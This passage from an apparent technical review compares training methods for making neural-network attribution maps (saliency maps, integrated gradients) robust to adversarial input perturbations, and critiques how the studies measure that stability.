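$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+\beta\,\big\|A_{\text{IG}}^{L}(x+\delta;\,x)\big\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\beta$ is a weight, not the Softplus parameter.

Adversarial training is linked to this method by completeness, which means that the signed attributions sum to exactly the rise in the loss, $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)$. Replacing the norm in IG-NORM with this sum and setting $\mu=1$ leaves only the worst-case loss, which is the adversarial training objective. Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a weak form of their method. Opposite contributions cancel in the sum but not in the norm, so if one feature contributes $+5$ to the loss and another $-5$, the sum is zero and the norm is 10.

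The two objectives coincide in a one-layer network, as Chalasani and colleagues also showed. This is because the attacker's best perturbation raises the loss through every feature, so no feature's contribution cancels another's.

The method also has the same weakness as their stability proof, because attributions between two nearby images can be much smaller than the change in the map a user sees. AAT avoids this by keeping the baseline fixed.

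The method still made attributions more robust in practice. On Fashion-MNIST, IG-SUM-NORM preserved 72% of the top 100 pixels under attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training and 39% for standard training. Its accuracy was 85.4%, about the same as adversarial training's 85.7%.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that resemble the image. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, turned this side effect into a training goal. If the gradient $g(x)$ always stays close to the image, then it can't change much when the image barely changes. The triangle inequality gives

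$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

The bound is correct but useful only when the match is very close. The same reasoning works for angles, which determine a rescaled map. If the gradient is always within 5 degrees of the image's direction, the map can turn between two images by at most 10 degrees plus the small angle between them. At $(1,1.01)$ and $(1.01,1)$, the gradient of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is about 45 degrees from the input, and the map turns by 90 degrees from one point to the other.

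The training loss is also weaker than the bound. It compares the cosine similarity between the image and the true class's gradient, $c_y$, with the similarity for the highest-scoring wrong class, $c_{i^*}$:

$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\big(1+e^{-(c_y-c_{i^*})}\big)$$

At each step, training finds a perturbed image that maximises this loss, then reduces that loss and the ordinary loss at the same image. The first loss depends only on the difference between the similarities, so a network with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with 0.4 and $-0.4$, although the bound is far worse for the second.

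On CIFAR-10, the method preserved 92.9% of the top-ranked pixels in attacked integrated-gradients maps, compared with 69.0% for adversarial training. It was also more accurate (89.8% against 87.3%).

Two later teams criticised the assumption that important pixels should look like the image. Ivankay and colleagues note that a black pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, however large its gradient is. In their tests on MNIST, where most of each image is black, the method preserved only 52% of the top pixels, compared with 76% for AAT. Changing the pixel range to $-1$ to 1 raised the method's figure to 58%, but also changed which gradients the loss favours. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2021) adds that the method draws attribution away from dark objects and towards bright backgrounds.

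### Shaping the distribution of scores

Sarkar and colleagues instead specify how the scores should be spread over the image. They had observed that maps were less stable when the true class's attribution was spread evenly, or when a wrong class received high attribution. Their first regulariser converts each map into a probability distribution with a softmax and compares it with the uniform distribution $U$:

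$$\text{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{wrong}})-\text{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. Minimising this expression concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels and evens out the map of the most likely wrong class. The expression doesn't compare maps before and after an attack, so any gain in stability comes from concentrated maps, which have been observed to be harder for an attack to change.

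The second regulariser does compare them. If a pixel's score moves towards or past zero, the regulariser penalises the size of the change. If the score moves further from zero, the regulariser multiplies the change by the original score, so the penalty is larger for pixels that mattered more.

Sarkar and colleagues calculate the change using the attributions between the original and perturbed images, which they say equal the difference between the two ordinary maps. Completeness guarantees this only for the total across features. In the two-feature example, the first feature's score falls from 1 to 0, but its attribution between the two points is $+0.005$, so the regulariser would treat a feature that lost all its attribution as one that gained a little.

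Their results still improved on the earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, the median top-$k$ intersection was 81.5%, compared with 72.1% for IG-SUM-NORM, at the same accuracy. Each regulariser alone reached about 79%, so the experiment doesn't show that the gain depends on either one in particular.

### Protecting the ranking of the top features

Users often see only the most important features, and the distance between two maps is a poor measure of whether those features have changed. Suppose a map is $(0.50,0.30,0.29,0.05)$. Changing it to $(0.50,0.29,0.30,0.05)$ moves it by only 0.014 but replaces one of the top two features. Changing it to $(0.80,0.50,0.29,0.05)$ moves it by 0.36 but keeps the same top two.

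Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, therefore train on the gaps between scores. For features $i$ and $j$, let $h_{ij}(x)=A_i(x)-A_j(x)$, where $A$ is the saliency map. An attacker swaps the two features by making a positive gap negative. The pair's explanation thickness is the average gap on the way from $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, averaged again over a distribution of such inputs:

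$$\Theta_{ij}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big((1-t)x+tx'\big)\,dt$$

The thickness of the top $k$ is the mean of $\Theta_{ij}$ over all pairs with $i$ inside the top $k$ and $j$ outside it. Calculating this in training would require many gradients per image, so the researchers use an estimated lower bound:

$$\Theta_{ij}(x)\;\gtrsim\;h_{ij}(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|$$

where $H_i$ is the row of the input Hessian for feature $i$. Their method, R2ET, widens the gaps and lowers the curvature:

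$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L-\mu_1\sum_{i\le k}\,\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x)+\mu_2\|H(x)\|\Big]$$

Nobody knows the correct ranking in advance, so each training step tries to preserve the ranking from the previous step.

The paper presents the estimate as a true bound, but the proof assumes that the gap changes linearly between $x$ and $x'$. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1.01)$, the gap is 1 and the Hessian is zero, so the formula gives a thickness of at least 1. Along the path to $(1.01,1)$, the gap is 1 for the first half and $-1$ for the second, so the actual average is 0. In training, R2ET estimates the Hessian from the difference between gradients at two nearby points, so it can detect a crease only if the crease lies between them.

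Chen, Guo and colleagues tested two attacks on eight datasets. One maximises the squared distance between maps, as in earlier norm-based attacks, and the other, a ranking attack, directly reduces the gaps $h_{ij}$. On brain networks from the ADHD dataset, the norm-based attack left 81% of an ordinary model's top features in place, while the ranking attack left 46%. The difference was much smaller on images, at 68% against 67% on CIFAR-10.

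The ranking attack did at least as much damage as the norm-based attack on seven of the datasets. The exception was a set of retinal scans, where the explanation ranked internal neurons instead of pixels, and the norm-based attack did more damage to every network trained with a defence. Testing with only a norm-based attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, but the ranking attack isn't always stronger.

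The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that were still in the top $k$ after the ranking attack, with $k=8$ for the tabular datasets (Bank and COMPAS) and $k=50$ for the others. The MNIST networks compared pairs of digits.

| Dataset | Standard training | Softplus | Hessian term only | Gap term only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
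| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

R2ET clearly improved on standard training for images and brain networks. On the two image datasets, however, the Hessian term alone did about as well, so the new ranking term added little there. It mattered most on ADHD and on the tabular data, although Softplus did best on COMPAS. (A variant of R2ET that compares only the closest pairs reached 78.0 on CIFAR-10.)

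Thickness also predicted how many steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair of features. For R2ET on COMPAS, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for the Hessian norm. But the researchers measured thickness on adversarial inputs, so some of the correlation comes from the way they measured it. With random Gaussian inputs, the correlation fell to 0.31.

The comparison leaves out the four earlier methods that train on attributions. Its baseline labelled adversarial training uses the label loss on inputs that disturb the feature ranking, so it isn't the standard method. Chen, Guo and colleagues say they chose a fast version to keep training times similar.

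### Cost, transfer and accuracy

The main practical objection is that training on attributions takes a lot of computation. Integrated gradients average many gradients, and an attacker must differentiate that average at every step. With 50 points on the path and seven attack steps, one image needs 350 gradients, each of which must be differentiated again during training. Sarkar and colleagues report that their method takes up to 20–25% longer to train than that of Chen, Wu and colleagues, but reply that producing explanations takes no longer once the model is trained. R2ET avoids the attack and adds two backward passes per training step. Its developers also argue that training against specific attacks can start an arms race, with attackers responding with more intense attacks.

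More computation may not solve the optimisation problem. When Chen, Wu and colleagues stopped training on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 but the attribution norm was still between 10 and 20. Training also became very unstable as networks got deeper. They link this instability to the use of second derivatives and call for better optimisers or architectures.

A second concern is that a network trained to stabilise one kind of map may not stabilise others. Ivankay and colleagues reply that their objective accepts any smooth attribution method, but a developer still has to choose one before training. They also attacked saliency maps on MNIST, using networks initialised with seven types of random weights. AAT preserved 30–39% of the top pixels, compared with 9–27% for standard training and 11–40% for adversarial training. AAT's scores varied less, but they were far below the 76% it achieved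 for integrated gradients.

Chen, Guo and colleagues trained R2ET on saliency maps but claim that it transfers to other attribution methods. On MNIST, the share of top features that survived rose from 68% to 89% for SmoothGrad and from 83% to 90% for integrated gradients. But on Adult, a tabular dataset, the share for integrated gradients fell from 72% to 54%.

The effect on accuracy varies widely. AAT lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the reduced ImageNet, but from 89.9% to 73.7% on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reached 80.3%. Ivankay and colleagues answer that developers can adjust the weight $\mu$. In AdvAAT, a larger weight makes the attribution maps more stable but the predictions less robust.

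Chen, Guo and colleagues say they compared only models with similar predictive performance, which they measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the ADHD dataset, where R2ET had its largest lead over the other defences, they report in the appendix an AUC of 0.72 for R2ET and 0.77 for standard training. R2ET may therefore have gained part of that lead by giving up some predictive performance.

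## What the direct comparisons of training methods show

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own method using their own network and attack. Three studies trained networks in several ways on the same data and tested all the maps with the same procedure. But each of these teams was also promoting its own method as a rival to adversarial training. The strength of the adversarial training varied greatly between the studies, which probably explains much of the disagreement in their results.

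### Weak training on CIFAR-10, strong training on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with three defences: adversarial training, their own Smooth Surface Regularization (which penalises the curvature of the loss) and IG-NORM (which penalises the attributions of a change in the loss). They attacked the maps of 500 images with the same budgets (2 to 16 levels per pixel value) and scoring as in their smoothing experiments, so dividing a score by 3 gives the average. The table gives the results for attacks on the top 20 pixels of the saliency map, with accuracy measured on training images.

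| Training | Cosine distance | Rank correlation | Top-20 intersection | Mass-centre shift | Accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.51 | 2.93 | – | – |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 2.01 | 0.43 | 3.09 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.45 | 2.21 | 0.68 | 2.54 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 2.75 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

Adversarial training lowered the average cosine distance from 0.23 to 0.18 and improved the rank correlation. But the share of the top 20 pixels that stayed in the top 20 after the attack fell from 17% to 14%, and the centre of mass moved slightly further. Smooth Surface Regularization did better than adversarial training on all four measures and took less time.

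The order partly reversed when the attacker aimed for a chosen target map. Adversarial training preserved 35% of the top 20 pixels, against 27% for Smooth Surface Regularization and 16% for standard training. For integrated gradients, its cosine distance was also lower than Smooth Surface Regularization's (0.29 against 0.33). However, the saliency map's centre of mass moved much further with adversarial training than with standard training (4.76 against 2.93).

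The bigger problem is the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues limited them to an L2 length of 0.25, and their appendix gives the pixel range as 0 to 255. Taken literally, the training attack could change one pixel value by a quarter of a level, or all 3,072 values by far less. The weakest attribution attack in the test could reach a length of 111, more than 400 times as much. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 would be a serious attack, and Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training gave much more stable maps on that scale. They left those results out because they had trained Smooth Surface Regularization, their own method, on the 0–255 range. They had multiplied its penalty by a million to suit that range, but apparently made no such adjustment for adversarial training.

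With such a small budget, adversarial training should hardly differ from standard training. Even the drop in cosine distance may have another cause, such as when each training run stopped. The researchers tried to keep training accuracy equal across the defences, but they don't give the standard network's accuracy. They trained 11 networks with Smooth Surface Regularization to see how much its results varied, and compared them with a single network for each of the other methods. The experiment provides evidence that Smooth Surface Regularization beats standard training, but little evidence on whether it beats adversarial training at a normal strength.

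IG-NORM had by far the most stable maps, but it classified only half of the training images correctly. Wang and colleagues used its default settings, found that it converged slowly and depended on the initial weights, and reported the best of several attempts. A half-trained network might have stable maps even without a penalty. To rule this out, they would have needed to compare IG-NORM with a standard network stopped at the same accuracy.

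A second test, in the same paper's appendix, is much more favourable to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues took a publicly released ResNet-50 that its developers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 8 levels per pixel value, which is within the range of the attribution attacks. The table compares it with the standard ResNet-50 from their smoothing experiments, again for attacks on the top pixels, here the top 1,000.

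| Map | Intersection, standard | Intersection, adversarial | Cosine distance, standard | Cosine distance, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.73 | 2.22 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 2.55 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.38 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Uniform Gradient | 1.52 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

For saliency maps, the share of the top 1,000 pixels that survived rose from 24% to 74%, and the centre of mass moved about a quarter as far. All four kinds of map improved on both measures in the table.

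The adversarially trained network's plain saliency map was more stable than the standard network's smoothed maps, whether from SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient. Applying SmoothGrad to the adversarially trained network lowered the cosine distance further, from 0.31 to 0.22, but barely changed the intersection. Integrated gradients were the most stable method on that network by both measures.

This is the strongest direct evidence in the three studies that adversarial training protects maps, but it rests on one released network whose accuracy Wang and colleagues don't give. They also didn't train networks with Smooth Surface Regularization or IG-NORM on ImageNet, so the test can't show which defence is best there.

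### Adversarial training against a large learning rate

The broadest comparison is in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026. On Imagenette, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared a large learning rate with adversarial training, a penalty on the length of the input gradient, and Softplus activations during training. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against small changes to the weights instead of the input.

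If an attack turns a map by an angle $\alpha$, the distance between the original and the new map, both scaled to length one, is

$$2\sin(\alpha/2)$$

so it runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a complete reversal. The table gives the average distance with its spread (lower is better), and the accuracy on validation images.

| Training | ResNet-50 distance | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 distance | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
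|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 77% | 0.11 ± 0.1 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 78% | 0.08 ± 0.0 | 68% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 79% | 0.10 ± 0.1 | 66% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 84% | 0.08 ± 0.1 | 74% |
| Softplus | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 75% | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 63% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 83% | 0.07 ± 0.0 | 73% |

On the ResNet-50, a distance of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees. Adversarial training reduced it to 12 degrees, and a large learning rate reduced it to 6. The gradient penalty did about as well as the large learning rate and gave slightly higher accuracy, but it made training roughly four times slower. Adversarial training adds one forward and one backward pass to each standard training step.

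The spreads are wide because some images' maps changed a lot and others hardly changed. With 500 images per network, the gap between adversarial and standard training is much too large to be explained by the choice of images. But the significance tests compare images rather than repeated training runs, so they don't measure how much retraining the networks would change the result.

The defences had little room to improve on the standard transformer, whose maps turned by only 6 degrees on average, compared with 4 to 6 degrees for the defended networks. A one-degree difference between two defences is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

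For integrated gradients on the ResNet-50, adversarial training reduced the distance from 0.10 to 0.04, slightly better than the large learning rate, which reduced it to 0.05. The gradient penalty reduced it to 0.08. The best defence therefore depends partly on which attribution method the user chooses.

Adversarial training was again fairly weak. The amount of computation it used corresponds to a single-step attack rather than the usual iterative one, and training added the loss on the perturbed images to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it. Mehrpanah and colleagues also favoured accurate networks when choosing each method's settings, which tends to select a small training budget. The accuracies are consistent with weak training, because adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on clean images and here it raised accuracy by a percentage point.

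All the competing methods also used the lower learning rate, because several became unstable at higher ones. The study therefore doesn't show how adversarial training would perform at the highest learning rate at which it stays stable. If the effects of adversarial training and a high learning rate add up, a developer would want to use both.

The test attack was small too. Mehrpanah and colleagues standardised the inputs and limited the perturbation to an L2 length of 1. Spread over an image's 150,528 values, that changes each one by about 0.3% of a standard deviation. A separate test with random perturbations raises doubts about how well the attack worked. They moved the standard ResNet-50's integrated gradients by 0.20 on average, twice as far as the attack did. Unless the random perturbations were larger than the adversarial ones, the attack on integrated gradients fell well short of the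 worst case. For saliency maps, the attack was clearly stronger than random perturbations (0.61 against 0.23). Adversarial training also helped less against random perturbations, lowering the distance only to 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the large learning rate.

The paper ranks the large learning rate first overall and adversarial training third. The ranking adds up each method's places for accuracy, stability, computation and the number of settings to tune, which favors methods that add nothing to ordinary training. The distances are more useful to someone who only wants stable maps. They support a large learning rate as a first step that takes little extra computation, and they show that even mild adversarial training helps, at least against small perturbations.

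### Sparser maps with a worse stability score

Rastogi, Dipkamal Bhusal and Md Tanvirul Alam reported a drawback of adversarial training that the other two studies didn't measure. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette in three ways: standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with their Gaussian filter inside the network. They tested the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

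The table gives their results for saliency maps. "Attacked accuracy" is the accuracy under attacks on the label. A higher Gini index means a sparser map, and a lower relative output stability means a more stable one.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Attacked accuracy | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
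| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Attacked accuracy | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Attacked accuracy | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
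| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the predictions far more robust and the maps much sparser. On Imagenette, it reduced accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the network still misclassified most attacked images. The Imagenette results therefore provide little evidence about the maps of robust networks.

The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the images and used structural similarity to compare the maps before and after. The standard networks' maps changed most on all three datasets, and the adversarially trained networks' maps changed less. This result agrees with the other two studies, but the test is easier because the researchers did not run an attribution attack.

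The result that goes the other way is relative output stability, which the team took from earlier work by Agarwal and co-workers. It compares the change in the map with the change in the network's class scores $z$:

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{A(x) - A(x')}{A(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The neighbours $x'$ lie close to $x$ and have the same predicted class. The numerator divides the change in each feature's attribution score by the original score. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means the map can change a lot while the class scores barely change.

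Adversarial training raised this ratio on every dataset, for both saliency maps and integrated gradients. Rastogi's team concluded that adversarial training makes explanations less stable relative to the output. But the ratio may have risen because its denominator fell, since adversarial training is designed to make the output change less.

Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 0.1 leaves the predicted class and the rescaled heatmap the same for every input. The relative change in the map is also the same, but the class scores now change by a tenth as much, so the ratio becomes ten times as large (as long as the denominator stays above $\epsilon_{\min}$). Shorter gradients can therefore make the ratio worse without changing what the user sees.

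This could fully explain the observed increases, which are small. On CIFAR-10, the ratio for saliency maps rose by 9%. If the relative change in the map had stayed the same, a 9% smaller change in the class scores would have produced this increase. The corresponding figures are 16% for Fashion-MNIST and 5% for Imagenette. The CIFAR-10 network's class scores probably became more than 9% steadier, since its accuracy under attack rose from 4.8% to 54.3%. If so, the relative change in the map must have shrunk as well, at least for the neighbours that set the maximum. The paper doesn't report the numerator and denominator separately, so this is an inference.

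Sparseness can also inflate the numerator. A rise of 0.01 is a 2% relative change for a score of 0.5, but a 100% change for a score of 0.01. Adversarial training produces many more scores close to zero, so tiny changes that a user wouldn't notice in the heatmap count for much more.

The ratio measures something relevant, since an attacker wants to change the map without disturbing the output. But attackers are usually limited by the size of the input change and the need to keep the label, and the denominator includes neither. A worse ratio is therefore poor evidence that adversarially trained networks are easier to manipulate, especially since attacks on the ImageNet network clearly suggested they are harder to manipulate.

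### Smoothing inside the network

To bring the ratio down, Rastogi's team placed the Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$ in a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of each network. A learned layer mixes the blurred signals at each position, and the block adds the result to the original feature map $F$ (the layer's grids of internal signals):

$$F + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(F)\big)$$

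The idea is that sharp fluctuations in the internal signals lead to sharp changes in the input gradient. But the block also passes the original signal $F$ through unblurred, so it can reduce the fluctuations' share of the total but doesn't remove them.

The block kept the maps about as sparse and made them more stable under Gaussian noise, most visibly on Imagenette. For saliency maps, it undid about two thirds of the increase in relative output stability on Fashion-MNIST, most of it on Imagenette and almost none on CIFAR-10, and the ratio stayed above that of standard training on all three. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, one table in the paper gives a ratio of 4.36 with smoothing and another gives 4.16. Standard training scored 4.25, so whether smoothing fully restored stability depends on which table is correct.

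The tests of other filters suggest that many of these differences are noise. The filters cover only 3 by 3 positions, but the paper's formula makes the Gaussian wider as the image gets larger. For an image 224 pixels wide, the standard deviation is about 34 positions, so the nine weights are equal to within 0.1% and the Gaussian filter is practically a mean filter. The team also trained networks with a mean filter, so the two versions should have given nearly the same results on Imagenette.

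The ratio for saliency maps was 2.77 with the Gaussian filter and 2.52 with the mean filter. This difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.14 difference between standard and adversarial training on Imagenette. If the team used the formula as printed, the difference between filters probably reflects variation between training runs, and the Imagenette comparison can't support the claim of a trade-off.

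The formula also gives a nearly uniform filter on the smaller images. The two versions were closer there for saliency maps (2.54 and 2.59 on CIFAR-10, 11.77 and 12.16 on Fashion-MNIST). The increase from adversarial training is larger than those gaps, so it is probably real on these two datasets. The improvement from smoothing is larger than the gap only on Fashion-MNIST.

Rastogi's team also checked faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the network's output degraded. On CIFAR-10, the score for integrated gradients rose from 0.42 with standard training to 0.49 with adversarial training, and smoothing did not change it. On Fashion-MNIST, the score went from 0.32 to 0.31, and smoothing lowered it to 0.28.

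The study with people gave clearer results. The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw saliency maps for 20 images, without knowing which network had produced them, and rated two statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that the participant trusted the classification on the basis of the map.

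| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement. Smoothing added a third of a point for sufficiency and only 0.06 for trust. When participants saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed one easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's map and 15% the standard one. In their comments, participants often described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but missing parts of the object's structure.

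## Which similarity measures and which attackers count

On the CIFAR-10 networks of Wang and colleagues, adversarial training made attacked maps more stable by cosine distance but less stable by top-20 intersection. Whether a defence works therefore depends on which changes to a map count as damage, and also on what causes them. Random noise is weak compared with a perturbation chosen by an attacker, and an attacker who trains the model can manipulate the maps without changing the input.

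### When a shift of one pixel counts as damage

In 2024 Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that top-$k$ intersection penalizes harmless changes. (The similarly titled *Rethinking Robustness*, from 2025, is by a different team.) The measure counts a pixel as lost when it drops out of the top $k$, even if the pixel next to it replaces it and the heatmap looks the same to a person, so random noise can look like a strong attack.

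Their alternative allows for small shifts. Let $S$ be the top $k$ pixels before the attack and $T$ the top $k$ after it. Let $N_w(S)$ be all the pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. The two locality-sensitive measures are

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{|T \cap N_w(S)|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of old top pixels that have a new one nearby, and recall is the share of new top pixels that have an old one nearby. With $w = 0$, both equal the top-$k$ intersection.

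Suppose the top three pixels are all in one row of an image, in columns 2, 5 and 8.

| Columns of the top pixels after the attack | Top-3 intersection | Precision, $w=1$ | Recall, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 20, 23, 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Top-3 intersection gives the same score whether the top pixels shift by one pixel or move across the image, while the new measures distinguish the two cases. In the middle row, the new top pixels all lie near an old one, but two of the three old locations have lost their attribution, so both new measures are needed.

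The scores rise a lot in practice. For one attacked flower photograph, 14% of the top 1,000 integrated-gradients pixels stayed in place, but precision was 37% with $w=1$ and 62% with $w=2$. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary networks had a top-$k$ intersection near 40% but precision above 90% with $w=1$.

However, larger windows make any two maps more likely to match. If 100 top pixels are scattered at random over an MNIST image, about 69% of the image is within one pixel of at least one of them. Two unrelated random maps would therefore score about 69%, compared with 13% for top-$k$ intersection. For 1,000 pixels on an ImageNet image of the usual size, they would score 62% with $w=3$ and 2% for top-$k$ intersection. The top pixels of real maps tend to cluster, so their baselines will differ, but a score of 90% on MNIST is still weaker evidence of similarity than it appears.

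Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels that aren't close neighbours, so that the map covers several parts of an object. For the same flower photograph, this raised recall with $w=2$ from 40% to 95%. Some of the increase must come from the windows covering more of the image, because they overlap less when the pixels are spread out.

They also surveyed people to support the new measures, and classified 70% of the answers as agreeing with precision at $w=3$ rather than with top-$k$ intersection. But they counted an answer as agreeing with precision at $w=3$ if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the attacked map. Only a preference for the original map counted for top-$k$ intersection. Someone choosing at random among these four answers would agree with precision at $w=3$ 75% of the time.

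Papers can also describe the same measure differently. Kendall's correlation normally runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated maps score about 0. Wang and Kong describe it as the proportion of feature pairs that keep their order, which would be about 0.5 for unrelated maps. Their scores for standard networks were as low as 0.150. As a proportion, that would mean an almost reversed ranking, so they presumably calculated the usual version.

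### How the new measures change the comparison

On the flower photographs, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM both made integrated gradients more stable than standard training did, as measured by top-$k$ intersection and the locality-sensitive measures. The results on ImageNet were mixed. Kamath and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one after randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by a fixed amount. The table gives the share of top pixels that stayed in place and the share that stayed within three pixels.

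| Map | In place, standard | In place, adversarial | Within 3 pixels, standard | Within 3 pixels, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |
| Integrated gradients | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |

Whether adversarial training gives more stable integrated gradients maps than standard training depends on the similarity measure. Its maps are less stable by top-$k$ intersection but slightly more stable when the measure allows small shifts. By both measures, its DeepLIFT maps are clearly more stable and its saliency maps are less stable.

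Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test, in which an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept about 85% of its top integrated-gradients pixels under deliberate attack. Kamath and colleagues used random noise, which should do less damage than a deliberate attack of the same size, yet only 19% of the top pixels stayed in place. The two tests must differ in some other way, such as the size of the noise, the network or how each team computed the maps. Until someone finds the cause, the Kamath table is weak evidence against adversarial training on large images.

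The scores also depend on what the attacker was trying to lower. Most of the deliberate attacks in this study targeted top-$k$ intersection. When the researchers targeted locality-sensitive precision instead, they expected a stronger attack but got a weaker one by both measures. They suggest that attacking these measures may need fundamentally different ideas, so the high scores may fall if someone finds a better attack.

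### Random noise and the worst case

Several robustness measures are defined as worst cases but calculated in practice as averages or from samples. Max-Sensitivity, for example, is the largest change that any perturbation within a given size can cause in a normalised map. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) estimates it by trying 50 random perturbations and keeping the largest change.

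This can miss almost all of the damage if the map is sensitive in only one direction, because a random perturbation of length $r$ barely moves that way when the number of input dimensions $d$ is large. Repeated attempts help little. An attacker can move the full distance $r$, while the best of $n$ random attempts covers, on average, a distance of at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, 50 random attempts reach at most 5% of the attacker's distance on average, and a million don't reach 10%. Real maps are usually sensitive in more than one direction, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues could disrupt the ranking of top pixels with random noise. A large change under random noise is good evidence of instability, but a small change doesn't rule out a much larger one under attack.

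Sampled noise also tests a narrow range of distances. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 in each value, almost every noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 1.66 from the original, give or take a few hundredths. *Rethinking Robustness* illustrates this concentration. It also reports that when the standard deviation was raised to 0.04, the network classified only about 25 of 1,000 noisy copies correctly, which leaves few usable comparisons for a test that requires the label to stay the same.

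They instead train a generative network for each image to produce similar pictures with the same label and a similar class score, then average the distance between the attribution maps. They wanted to rate attribution methods separately from the model. An existing sensitivity measure ranked the methods differently for well-trained and barely trained networks, but theirs ranked them in the same order for both.

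This is less useful for comparing training methods. An average over generated images can also miss the worst case. A network can lower the raw distance between maps by shrinking its gradients, without changing the displayed heatmap. The method's definition also allows the class score to change by at most a set amount, but the printed training loss rewards a drop of at least that amount.

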